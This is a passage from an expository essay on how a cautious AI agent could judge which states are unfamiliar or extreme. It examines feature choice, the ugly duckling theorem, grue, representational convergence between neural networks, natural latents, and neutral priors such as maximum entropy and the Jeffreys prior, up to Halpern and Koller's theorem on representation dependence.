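Some detectors flag an input when there is high uncertainty about which of the network's possible parameter settings is right. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier with this kind of uncertainty on increasing amounts of familiar data. As its uncertainty shrank, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images. This matters for agents that rely on their own uncertainty. The lava robot avoided the problem because its lava feature never came up in training, but a system whose features register something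 new as a mixture of familiar things lacks that protection.

Researchers are also trying other features. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines whether a fixed nonlinear transformation separates normal data more clearly from anomalies that add random variation without shifting the average. The Mahalanobis score already rises on average for such anomalies without the transformation. This approach exploits the dependence on coordinates, which makes sense when the designer has a particular kind of anomaly in mind.

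*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses a feature inside a robot's control network that tracks the robot's progress on its task. In unfamiliar states the robot usually can't make progress, so the feature stops rising, which is the warning sign. This helps detect when a robot is stuck, but it would give no warning if the robot did harm while still making progress, as when the robot in the vase experiment walked straight through the vase on its way to the door.

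All of these methods still depend on a description. A ratio of two densities is the same in all coordinates, but someone has to supply the second distribution. One way is to guess what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that prompt a language model for classes similar to the known ones and use them in training as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but often failed to flag hamsters and mice.

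## Similarity between states and the choice of features

An agent could also compare states by counting the features they share, and treat a new state as unusual if it shares few with familiar states. Yes/no features, such as "the window is open", have no scale to stretch, so counting them avoids the coordinate problems of distance and density. But the count depends on which features are on the list, and if the list includes every possible feature, every pair of different states is equally similar.

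### Counting every property

If we describe the family's house only by its boiler (old or new) and its temperature (20 or 35 degrees), it has four possible states. For years the house was at 20 degrees with the old boiler. Now the new boiler is in place, and the heating program has to determine whether 20 or 35 degrees would be more like the past.

A yes/no property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't. If we treat properties that apply to exactly the same states as one property, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of them, because each of the four states can either have the property or lack it. Any two states have exactly 2 × 2 = 4 of these properties in common, because each of the other two states can either have or lack a property that the pair shares.

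| Properties the past state shares with 20 degrees and the new boiler | Properties the past state shares with 35 degrees and the new boiler |
|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 20 degrees with the old boiler, or 35 with the new |
| 20 degrees, or the old boiler | 35 degrees, or the old boiler |
| 20 degrees, or the new boiler | 20 degrees, or the new boiler |
| The property every state has | The property every state has |

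With n states, the same argument shows that every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Satosi Watanabe, who published the result in the 1960s, named it the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. As Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, each state in a pair also has 2ⁿ⁻² properties that the other lacks. If we measure similarity by dividing the number of shared properties by the number that at least one of the two states has, every pair has a similarity of one third.

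### Fewer properties, or weighted ones

It is hard to state a general rule that excludes properties like "35 degrees, or the old boiler", which don't seem to be real properties, and keeps useful ones. Blumson tries several rules. One admits only properties that something actually has, but this makes no difference, because any property that two real things share passes the test. Another admits only the most specific properties, each true of a single state. This removes too much, because different states then have nothing in common and every pair of them has a similarity of zero.

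In an influential compromise, the philosopher David Armstrong accepted "red and square" as a property if something is both, but rejected "not red" and "red or square". However, "red" applies to exactly the same things as "red, or both red and square", which makes it an "or" of two properties. Armstrong's rule forbids this unless "red" and "red and square" are the same property. Blumson, following an argument by John Bacon, shows that each thing can then have at most one property, so different things again have no properties in common.

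Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties and give them different weights. Suppose "20 degrees" counts three times and each of the other 15 properties counts once. The past state then shares a total weight of 6 with the state with 20 degrees and the new boiler, but only 4 with the state with 35 degrees and the new boiler. If "20 degrees with the old boiler, or 35 with the new" counts three times instead, the totals swap.

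Logic limits the weights only slightly. On Blumson's account, a narrow property should weigh at least as much as a broader one that includes it, so "red and square" weighs at least as much as "red". This rule doesn't help with the heating program, because the two properties that were counted three times both apply to two of the four states, and neither includes the other. (Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proved, in a related theorem about probability, that a method of inference unaffected by changes of vocabulary can conclude hardly anything beyond what logic implies.) The weights therefore have to come from something other than logic. Blumson leaves open whether they measure importance to somebody, as Nelson Goodman thought, or an objective naturalness, as David Lewis did.

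### Grue, and a program that keeps the house "snug"

Goodman had already challenged the idea that ordinary properties are obviously better than artificial ones. In 1955 he defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two claims make different predictions about emeralds not examined before that date.

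Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Suppose "bleen" means the reverse of "grue", blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of the same dependence on language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

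The heating program can have the same problem. Suppose it calls the house "snug" at 20 degrees with the old boiler or at 35 with the new one, and "unsnug" otherwise. If the program describes the house by whether it is snug and which boiler it has, this description contains the same information as temperature and boiler, because either pair of facts determines the other.

| State with the new boiler | Features shared with the past, using temperature and boiler | Features shared with the past, using snugness and boiler |
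|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | Temperature | None |
| 35 degrees | None | Snugness |

In the program's vocabulary, the house has been snug for as long as the record goes back, and leaving it at 20 degrees would be a change. Suppose the program has learned that the family likes a snug house but is unsure how they would feel about an unsnug one. If it is designed to avoid states it is unsure about, it will treat the drastic state as the familiar one and turn the heating up to 35 degrees, which could make somebody dangerously ill.

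A program can make this mistake even without an odd invented word. Given the limits of the two boilers, "snug" in practice means "about as hot as the boiler can make it". An engineer could reasonably record the percentage of the boiler's capacity in use, and a program with only this number would have a record of a house kept near 100%.

In a later essay, *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman argued that calling two things similar means little until we specify in what respect. For example, which bags at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A bystander may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Goodman also denied that similarity explains how we make predictions, because the future will be like the past in some respect whatever happens. Likewise, an instruction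 to keep the world similar to how it was means little until it specifies in what respects.

### Entrenchment, natural kinds and natural properties

Goodman's own solution to the grue problem was to prefer predicates that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. People have made many predictions about green things and hardly any about grue ones. We can check how people have used predicates, so we can use this criterion to choose between them. It favours "20 degrees" over "snug", but it gives less reason to reject "near full capacity", which is a common phrase in engineering.

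For an AI system, it is hard to decide whose predictions should count. If the system's own record counts, any feature it has used successfully is entrenched, and predictions about snugness would have been exactly as successful as predictions about temperature until the new boiler arrived. If only human usage counts, the system inherits features that people have found useful. That is an advantage, but human usage gives little guidance about states that nobody has needed to describe.

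W. V. Quine's 1969 essay on natural kinds starts from the sense of similarity that people and other animals are born with. Natural selection favoured animals whose sense of similarity led to good predictions, so ours works fairly well in the surroundings where it evolved. Science then improves on it. For example, biologists classify the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, even though it looks more like an ordinary mouse.

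Quine's account explains why people find green more natural than grue, but an AI system has a different history and needn't share the preference. We could give it the categories of current science instead. These would include temperature and leave out snugness, so we would know which features to use for prediction. They are less helpful for judging what is drastic, because chemistry classifies both a candle flame and a house fire as combustion.

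David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The most natural are the fundamental properties of physics, such as charge and mass, which he leaves to physics to identify. Other properties are more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of these. But as Blumson points out, the fundamental properties aren't the respects in which everyday objects usually resemble each other.

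Lewis's account implies that some everyday properties are more natural than others, but we mostly can't use it to work out which. A definition of "somebody in the house is ill" in terms of charge and mass would be far too long to write, so we couldn't compare its length with that of other definitions. We can guess that "the air is at 35 degrees" has a much shorter definition. If so, an agent that weighted features by naturalness would give more weight to a change in temperature than to an illness.

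### Do capable learners arrive at the same features?

Designers might not need a theory of natural properties if every capable learner ended up with much the same features. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

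They tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model represented the images and a language model represented the captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest other pairs in each model and counted how many the two models had in common. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more items to choose from. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest items was 0.135 with 1,024 items, compared with about 0.01 by chance. With 15 million items, it fell to 0.008. The overlap for the single nearest item fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models that both learned from images, or both from text, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

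In a small collection, a vision model and a language model can pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but the models weight features differently. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between the models' neighbours stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

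Longer captions only partly closed the gap. The researchers compared models on photographs from 1,000 categories, with captions of up to 500 words. They measured agreement between two models by correlating their rankings of all the distances between items. By this measure, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Agreement between vision and language models had stopped improving by the time captions reached 100 to 250 words. More capable language models may not close the gap either, since recent ones no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

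Other researchers have examined whether the models agree on distances as well as neighbours. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in another. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA tends to be higher for wider networks even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because they have more pairs of layers and researchers usually report the best-matching pair.

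To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, recalculated the best score each time, and used a high value from these shuffled runs as the new zero. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

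You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this agreement isn't only local. They compared the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, and found that more capable models shared more links. They then gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with τ = 1 but only 0.00007 with τ = 0.01. As the researchers made τ smaller, the models' agreement fell and the advantage of more capable models shrank.

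In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links in such networks join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the local one. They also found that the correction for chance can itself cause the loss of trend in CKA. In one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, but the corrected trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead of the best match. They conclude that convergence on distances remains possible but unproven.

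Shi and colleagues also prove that the training objective can affect distances. In their simplified model, two learners see unlimited data from the same source but train on different objectives. If the first learner puts two items at a squared distance D, the second puts them at

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a constant. The second distance always rises with the first, so both learners rank all the distances in the same order. But suppose t = 0.5 and the first learner puts one state at a squared distance of 1 from normal and another at 3. The second learner puts them at 1.26 and 1.90. An agent that avoided anything beyond 2 would avoid the more distant state if it used the first learner's features, and would accept both states if it used the second's.

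Agreement on the order would still be valuable, because an agent could then rank states by their distance from normal, and its designer would only have to choose the cut-off. The evidence from large networks shows agreement only on broad categories, and some of that agreement probably comes from training on similar internet data.

These tests also use ordinary photographs and captions. Before the new boiler arrived, a program that tracked temperature and one that tracked snugness would have grouped past days the same way, so both would have passed any test on the family's records. They would have differed only on states that hadn't occurred yet, where a cautious agent most needs the right features.

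### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach convergence through mathematics and ask when one model's concepts are guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a latent variable, meaning something that the agent infers and doesn't observe directly. Their guarantee applies if Alice's latent Λ meets two conditions:

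- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in either of two distant regions would give the temperature of both, and once we know it, we can learn practically nothing about the detailed motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

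If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's latent determines Alice's. By redundancy, we can calculate Alice's latent as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), and the two always agree. Once we fix Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

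No weaker condition would give Alice the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once we know X₁. Alice's latent would then have to be something we can work out from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so we must be able to work out Alice's latent from X₂ alone too, which means it has to satisfy redundancy.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The two results usually match. If every bias is equally likely at the start, knowing the second result leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

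Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires that X₁ and X₂ share some quantity and are otherwise independent, so most useful examples are approximate. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a forum post on the same theory, suggests searching data for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent.

The guarantee depends on the two agents making the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that when their predictions are only approximately the same, their natural latents needn't contain even approximately the same information. This matters for unfamiliar states, because people and an AI system have had little chance to compare predictions about such states.

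Even where the guarantee applies, it doesn't exclude snugness. Suppose that readings from either of two rooms reveal both the temperature and which boiler is running, and that the rooms are otherwise independent. Temperature and boiler together are then a natural latent, but so are snugness and boiler together, because each pair determines the other. Any invertible renaming of a natural latent is also a natural latent. The conditions therefore determine which information two agents share, but not which features they use to express it. Ventilation rate would likewise qualify if and only if residence time did, so an agent can't use the theory to choose which of them to measure distance in.

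### Shared features and what people value

The conditions for a natural latent don't depend on what anyone wants. A room's temperature is a natural latent whether or not anybody lives there. But some things that people care about may leave evidence in only one place. If the only evidence that a grandmother dislikes the heat is what she says in her own room, her dislike fails the redundancy condition for any comparison between that room and the kitchen.

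How we divide the world into parts also matters, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on a division. If we compare the left and right halves of a room, the condition of a vase on the left usually isn't part of a natural latent, because the right half contains no sign of it. If we compare the room today with the room tomorrow, the vase's condition can be part of one, because it is usually the same on both days. An agent that looked only for information common to both halves of the room could overlook the vase.

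Learners can also agree because they make the same mistake, as the reward models did when they all overrated answers containing lists. Two networks might both group photographs by the kind of object they contain, and so put a broken vase close to an intact one. That grouping would be right for someone organizing a database of pictures, but it would treat the difference between a broken and an intact vase as small, and that difference was important for the robot in the vase experiments.

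Shared features would still help people communicate with an AI system. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to understand each other should use words for natural latents, because each agent's model will contain a counterpart of each latent. If "fire" refers to the same states for the heating program as for the family, they can tell it that fires are bad without defining fire in terms of sensor readings. The program could then identify the states the warning covers, but it would still have to learn from the family that fires are bad, and how bad they are compared with a cold house.

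## Priors meant to express ignorance

An agent that doesn't know which states are unusual could start from a prior that favours none of them, and count as extreme whatever that prior makes improbable. It would need no record of the past and no list of important features. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules for constructing a neutral prior. The prior here is a probability distribution over states or events, although the same rules could supply one over objectives. Each rule works only after somebody has chosen a description, a set of symmetries or a statistical model.

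### The principle of indifference

The oldest rule is what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the principle of indifference. If we have no reason to expect one of several alternatives more than another, we should give them all the same probability. If a prize is hidden behind one of three doors, each door gets 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* says the principle works well here, since it seems implausible that describing the doors differently would undermine the answer.

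Continuous quantities are harder, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed with an imaginary cube factory. The factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and we know nothing else about them. If every side length is equally likely, the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot with probability 1/2. But a side of at most 1/2 foot is equivalent to a face area of at most 1/4 square foot, which has probability 1/4 if every area is equally likely, and to a volume of at most 1/8 cubic foot, which has probability 1/8 if every volume is equally likely.

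| Event | Side uniform | Face area uniform | Volume uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side at most 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Side at most 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Side at least 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.078 | 0.115 |

Suppose an agent calls an event extreme if its prior probability is below 5%. If it starts from side lengths, it finds very large cubes extreme and very small ones ordinary. If it starts from areas or volumes, it finds the reverse. (It can't look for low density instead, because a uniform prior has the same density everywhere.)

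In *Simplicity and indifference*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes the principle of indifference as giving equal probability to propositions that are similar in a certain respect, and says it is tricky to explain what should count as similarity. The principle therefore needs an answer to Goodman's question about similarity in general. One proposed answer, from physics, uses volumes of physical states, and another, from the theory of computation, uses the length of computer programs.

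A finite list of alternatives doesn't avoid the difficulty, because somebody has to decide how finely to divide it. The probability theorist Terrence Fine objected that if we are ignorant about some alternatives, we are just as ignorant about their subdivisions, yet applying the principle to the subdivisions gives different probabilities. The same objection applies to a prior over objectives. With hypotheses A and B at even odds, the heating program's average reward at 35 degrees was zero. If the designer lists two versions of A that differ only about humidity and gives all three hypotheses equal probability, the average falls to −5 and the program leaves the thermostat at 20. With two versions of B instead, the average rises to 5 and the program turns up the heat.

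Experiments can sometimes show which division is right. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two boxes. If we can tell the particles apart, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a box in two of them, so the probability of sharing is 1/2. If we can't, there are three arrangements (both left, both right, one in each), and the probability is 2/3. If two particles can never share a box, the probability is 0. Photons follow the second rule and electrons the third, while no known particles follow the first. Physicists had to learn this by studying nature, which an agent that starts from ignorance hasn't done.

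### Bertrand's chord and Jaynes's symmetries

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the principle of indifference goes wrong when we apply it to events. He proposed applying it to whole problems instead, so that we assign the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge. If a problem has an answer, then, that answer can't depend on details the problem leaves out.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tried this on a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and pick a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, how likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's side? It is longer exactly when its midpoint is within half a radius of the centre. If the midpoint's distance from the centre is uniform, the probability is 1/2. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere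 in the disc, the probability is 1/4, because the inner disc has a quarter of the area. If we fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose its direction uniformly, the probability is 1/3, because the corner spans 60 of the 180 degrees available.

Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify which way the observer faces, so the probability of a midpoint can depend only on its distance r from the centre. Nor does it specify the circle's size. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses any larger one around it, and the distribution has to have the same form for both. For a circle of radius R, this requires the midpoint to lie within r of the centre with probability

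(r/R)^q

for some positive constant q. A long chord then has probability (1/2)^q. This still allows 1/2, with q = 1, and 1/4, with q = 2, but the distribution behind the answer 1/3 doesn't have this form. Finally, the question doesn't specify the circle's position. If we slide the circle sideways, a straw that crosses it in both positions has its midpoint at two different distances, and the probabilities match only if q = 1. So the answer is 1/2.

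Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords agreed closely with the prediction. Jaynes attributed the agreement to lack of skill, since someone who can't reliably hit the circle certainly can't toss straws to produce one pattern of lengths on it and a different pattern on a circle next to it.

The physicist Alon Drory disputes that these symmetries pick out a single answer. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) derives all three of Bertrand's answers from rotation, scale and position. This is possible because what each symmetry requires depends on how we select the chord. Suppose we stand a pointed stick at a random point on the circle and let it fall. The point of release must then stay on the circle's edge when the circle's size or position changes, and the symmetries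 give a probability of 1/3 for a long chord. Drory released a stick 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times and marked a long chord in 123 of those, a proportion of 0.339.

Both experiments came out as predicted, but each tested a particular way of making chords, so neither could show which prior suits somebody who has no idea how the chords are made. Swanson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from logic in *The Principles of Probability*. Under a formal version of the principle of indifference, the only requirement on the answer to Bertrand's problem is that it not depend on direction, and every probability from 0 to 1 meets that requirement.

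Jaynes acknowledged that some problems have too many symmetries. In one example, a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if the share of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed. Jaynes thought this problem left so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy every symmetry.

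Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, finds exactly two strategies for resolving Bertrand's paradox. One is to argue, as Jaynes does, that the question has a single answer. The other is to separate it into several questions, each with its own answer. The second strategy fits Drory's results better, but it gives a cautious agent little help because the agent would have to know what process will produce the states it is considering. Often that process is the plan it is trying to judge.

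### Maximum entropy

Maximum entropy, which Jaynes also championed, extends indifference to an agent that knows something. Among all the distributions that fit its knowledge, the agent picks the one with the highest entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of state i. Entropy is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With a finite number of states and no other information, the rule gives them all the same probability.

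Suppose the ventilation fan has speeds 1, 2 and 3, and the program's only information is that the average speed is 2.5. Maximum entropy gives the three speeds probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. If the program also records whether a window is open, but only when the fan is at speed 2, it has four states. The same rule and the same average now give speed 1 a probability of 0.06. An agent that classifies anything with a probability below 0.1 as extreme would therefore now classify speed 1 as extreme because of how it records speed 2.

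*Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, by Halpern and Koller, opens with two examples of this kind. In one, a program has only the word "colourful" and no information about an object, so maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If the program instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them applies, the probability is 7/8, because at least one word applies in seven of the eight possible combinations of yes and no.

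In the other example, the program learns that half of all birds fly. If its words are "bird" and "fly", it has four states, and giving them equal probability fits what it has learned. The probability that something is a bird is then 1/2. If its words are "bird" and "flying bird", it has only three states, because every flying bird is a bird. Equal probabilities still fit, but the probability that something is a bird is now 2/3.

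This is awkward for an agent that treats improbable events as extreme. Suppose an engineer gives the heating program ten yes/no features, one for each danger they can think of, such as a fire or a gas leak. With no further information, maximum entropy assigns a probability of 1/1,024 to a house with none of these dangers. The program would count this safe house as an extreme event, and adding more dangers to the list would make it even more improbable.

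For a continuous variable, the result of the maximum-entropy rule in its usual form depends on the coordinates. If a cube's side length is between 0 and 1, the maximum-entropy distribution is uniform over side length, face area or volume, depending on which one the agent uses. This is the same problem as in the cube factory.

### The Jeffreys prior

In 1946 the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that does give the same answer in all coordinates. It applies to the unknown parameters of a statistical model, which specifies how probable each possible observation would be for each value of the parameters. If the parameters are θ and the model gives observation X the density f(X|θ), the Jeffreys prior is

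π(θ) ∝ √det I(θ), with I(θ)ᵢⱼ = E[−∂² log f(X|θ) / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ],

where E is the average over observations. The matrix I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely observations could determine the parameters near θ. When we change coordinates, the square root of its determinant changes by exactly the factor in the change-of-variables formula for densities, so the probability of every event stays the same.

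Suppose the family's fan can produce any rate from 0.2 to 5 air changes an hour, and a meter measures the rate x with a normally distributed error of fixed standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the density for a reading y is −(y − x)²/2σ² plus a constant. Its second derivative with respect to x is −1/σ², so the Fisher information is 1/σ² at every rate and the prior is uniform in x. The probability of a rate above 4 is therefore 1/4.8, or about 0.21.

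If we describe the house by its residence time t = 1/x instead, the Fisher information is 1/(σ²t⁴) and the prior is proportional to 1/t². A rate above 4 means a residence time between 0.2 and 0.25. Integrating 1/t² over that range gives 5 − 4 = 1, and integrating over the whole range from 0.2 to 5 gives 4.8, so the probability is again 0.21.

The rule therefore solves the cube factory's problem, but it requires a model, which here describes a meter. A different meter might measure the residence time with a fixed error, or the rate with a fixed percentage error, which is nearly a fixed error in its logarithm.

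| What the meter measures with a fixed error | Probability of a rate above 4 | Probability of a rate below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Residence time | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Logarithm of the rate | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A program that counts anything less than 5% likely as extreme would count stale air as extreme with the first meter, strong airflow with the second, and neither with the third. The three scales disagreed in the same way when we measured distance from normal, but here the choice of meter decides the result before the program has taken a reading.

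Jeffreys wasn't satisfied with the general rule either. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) describes a case in which several groups of measurements have different unknown means but share an unknown standard deviation. Given the same group average and the same pooled variance from 30 measurements, the rule leaves us no more uncertain about a group's mean when estimating ten means than when estimating one. Jeffreys found this unacceptable and recommended treating the means separately from the other parameters, which requires someone to decide which parameters are means. James Berger (2025) notes the same failure for the normal mean, but adds that with a single unknown parameter the rule gives close to the best possible answers by non-Bayesian standards.

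Jeffreys also changed his view of what such priors represent. In 1931 he wrote that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. By the 1950s he thought that scientists could settle the choice of prior by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. He answered "but who needs a definition?" when another statistician remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing".

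Later work on reference priors takes the same attitude. According to *Reference Analysis*, these priors are agreed standards for scientific communication and don't represent anyone's personal beliefs. Statisticians construct a separate one for each inference problem, so that the data dominate the conclusion about the quantity of interest. A cautious agent would have to know which quantity is of interest before it could construct one, and part of its uncertainty about what people value is uncertainty about which quantity that is.

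Choosing a prior by convention works well when scientists have plenty of data, because different reasonable priors then lead to nearly the same conclusions. Kass and Wasserman warn that trusting any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. An agent that must judge states it has never seen is in that position.

### What Halpern and Koller proved

Halpern and Koller show that any rule that does not depend on the choice of description, including any rule not yet found, fails to provide most of what a neutral prior was supposed to provide.

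They start by defining an inference procedure very broadly. It takes a knowledge base, which is a set of constraints on probabilities, such as "the probability of rain is at least 2/3". Many distributions usually satisfy the constraints. The procedure selects one or more of them, if any exist, and accepts whatever is true of every distribution it selected. Logical entailment selects every distribution that fits, and maximum entropy selects only the most even one.

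A redescription is a map f that takes each event in one description to an event in another and preserves "or" and "not". It is faithful if an event S implies an event T exactly when f(S) implies f(T), so it neither adds nor removes logical connections. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" is faithful, but replacing both "hot" and "humid" with "stuffy" is not, because it makes the two equivalent. Faithful maps include all reparametrizations, as well as refinements, which split states into finer ones.

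A procedure is representation-independent if, for every faithful map between the descriptions it covers, it infers a statement θ from a knowledge base KB exactly when it infers the translation of θ from the translation of KB.

The main theorem concerns objective knowledge bases, which state only that some event T is certain. For these, every representation-independent procedure is "essentially entailment", meaning that if it concludes that the probability of S is strictly between α and β, the knowledge base already implies that the probability is at least α and at most β. The procedure can conclude that S has probability 1 if T guarantees S, and 0 if T rules it out. In every other case, it can conclude nothing stronger than that the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the procedure covers descriptions with every finite number of states and the combination of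 any two descriptions it covers.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose a procedure, given no information, assigns a probability above 0.01 to an object being colourful. We can faithfully map "colourful" to "shade number 1" in a description that distinguishes at least 100 shades, so shade number 1 must also have a probability above 0.01. The same goes for every other shade. A hundred mutually exclusive shades would then have a total probability above 1, which is impossible. An upper limit fails in the same way, because limiting an event's probability to 0.99 gives its opposite a probability of at least 0.01.

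A cautious agent needs these upper limits. If the ventilation program's information guarantees that the rate is between 0.2 and 5, a representation-independent procedure can assign probability 0 to a rate of 6, but it can't limit the probability of a rate above 4.9 to less than 5%, or even less than 99%. Past records alone don't help, because they are objective information too. A record that the house was above 25 degrees on 12 of the last 1,000 days doesn't logically settle whether it will be that warm tomorrow, so the procedure can establish only that the probability isn't 0 or 1.

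The theorem doesn't cover knowledge bases that contain real probabilities. For those, Halpern and Koller found representation-independent procedures that go beyond entailment, but nobody would want to use the one they give as an example. It infers that an event has a probability of at least 1/3 from the sole premise that the probability is at least 1/4.

A more useful procedure would treat things as independent unless given information to the contrary. Halpern and Koller define a minimal version of this default. Suppose the knowledge base concerns only one part of the description. For any event S in that part and any event T in a separate part, the probability of both should equal the probability of S times the probability of T. They prove that no procedure with this default can be representation-independent if it accepts constraints of the form "the probability of S is between α and β".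 So a procedure that conditions on new facts in the usual way can't both be representation-independent and ignore irrelevant facts. For example, a heating program that ignored the colour of a neighbour's car when estimating the fire risk would have to give up either representation independence or the usual way of conditioning.

They also tried a stronger requirement, which they call robustness. A robust procedure keeps its conclusions when we add constraints that connect the old vocabulary to a new one without restricting the old one. Under mild conditions on which knowledge bases the procedure accepts, a robust procedure concludes essentially only what each knowledge base entails, even when the knowledge base includes probabilities.

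The colour argument uses only natural redescriptions, so it doesn't depend on whether faithful maps are too broad a class. Halpern and Koller agree that some faithful maps look unreasonable, such as one that turns a claim about one object into a claim about a hundred named ones, but their method of proof worked against every other definition they tried.

### Does a choice of language carry information?

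Many machine learning researchers hold that a learner can't generalise beyond its data without some bias, and the results support this view. On this view, part of that bias belongs in the choice of language. An engineer who gives a program the word "colourful" and no words for single colours has judged that the difference between red and blue doesn't matter much. A procedure that treats this vocabulary differently from one with words for single colours is using that judgement.

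Halpern and Koller think this is only partly right. They imagine two agents, one with sensors for temperature and motion, the other with sensors for colour and distance. Both can describe how far away a tree is, but neither has observed anything yet. It seems unreasonable that they should hold different beliefs about the tree and would trade those beliefs if they swapped sensors. The Jeffreys prior has this defect in the ventilation example, where a new meter changes the program's beliefs about the air before the meter takes its first reading.

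Whether a vocabulary carries information therefore depends on how the agent got it. If designers chose the features because they know which differences matter to the family, the agent has good reason to rely on them. If the features are just what a cheap sensor happened to provide, a prior built from them reflects the sensor more than the house.

### Invariance under chosen redescriptions

Halpern and Koller propose requiring invariance only under redescriptions that somebody has judged reasonable. They would let a program refine "colourful" into "red, blue or green", but not turn "red" into "sparrow".

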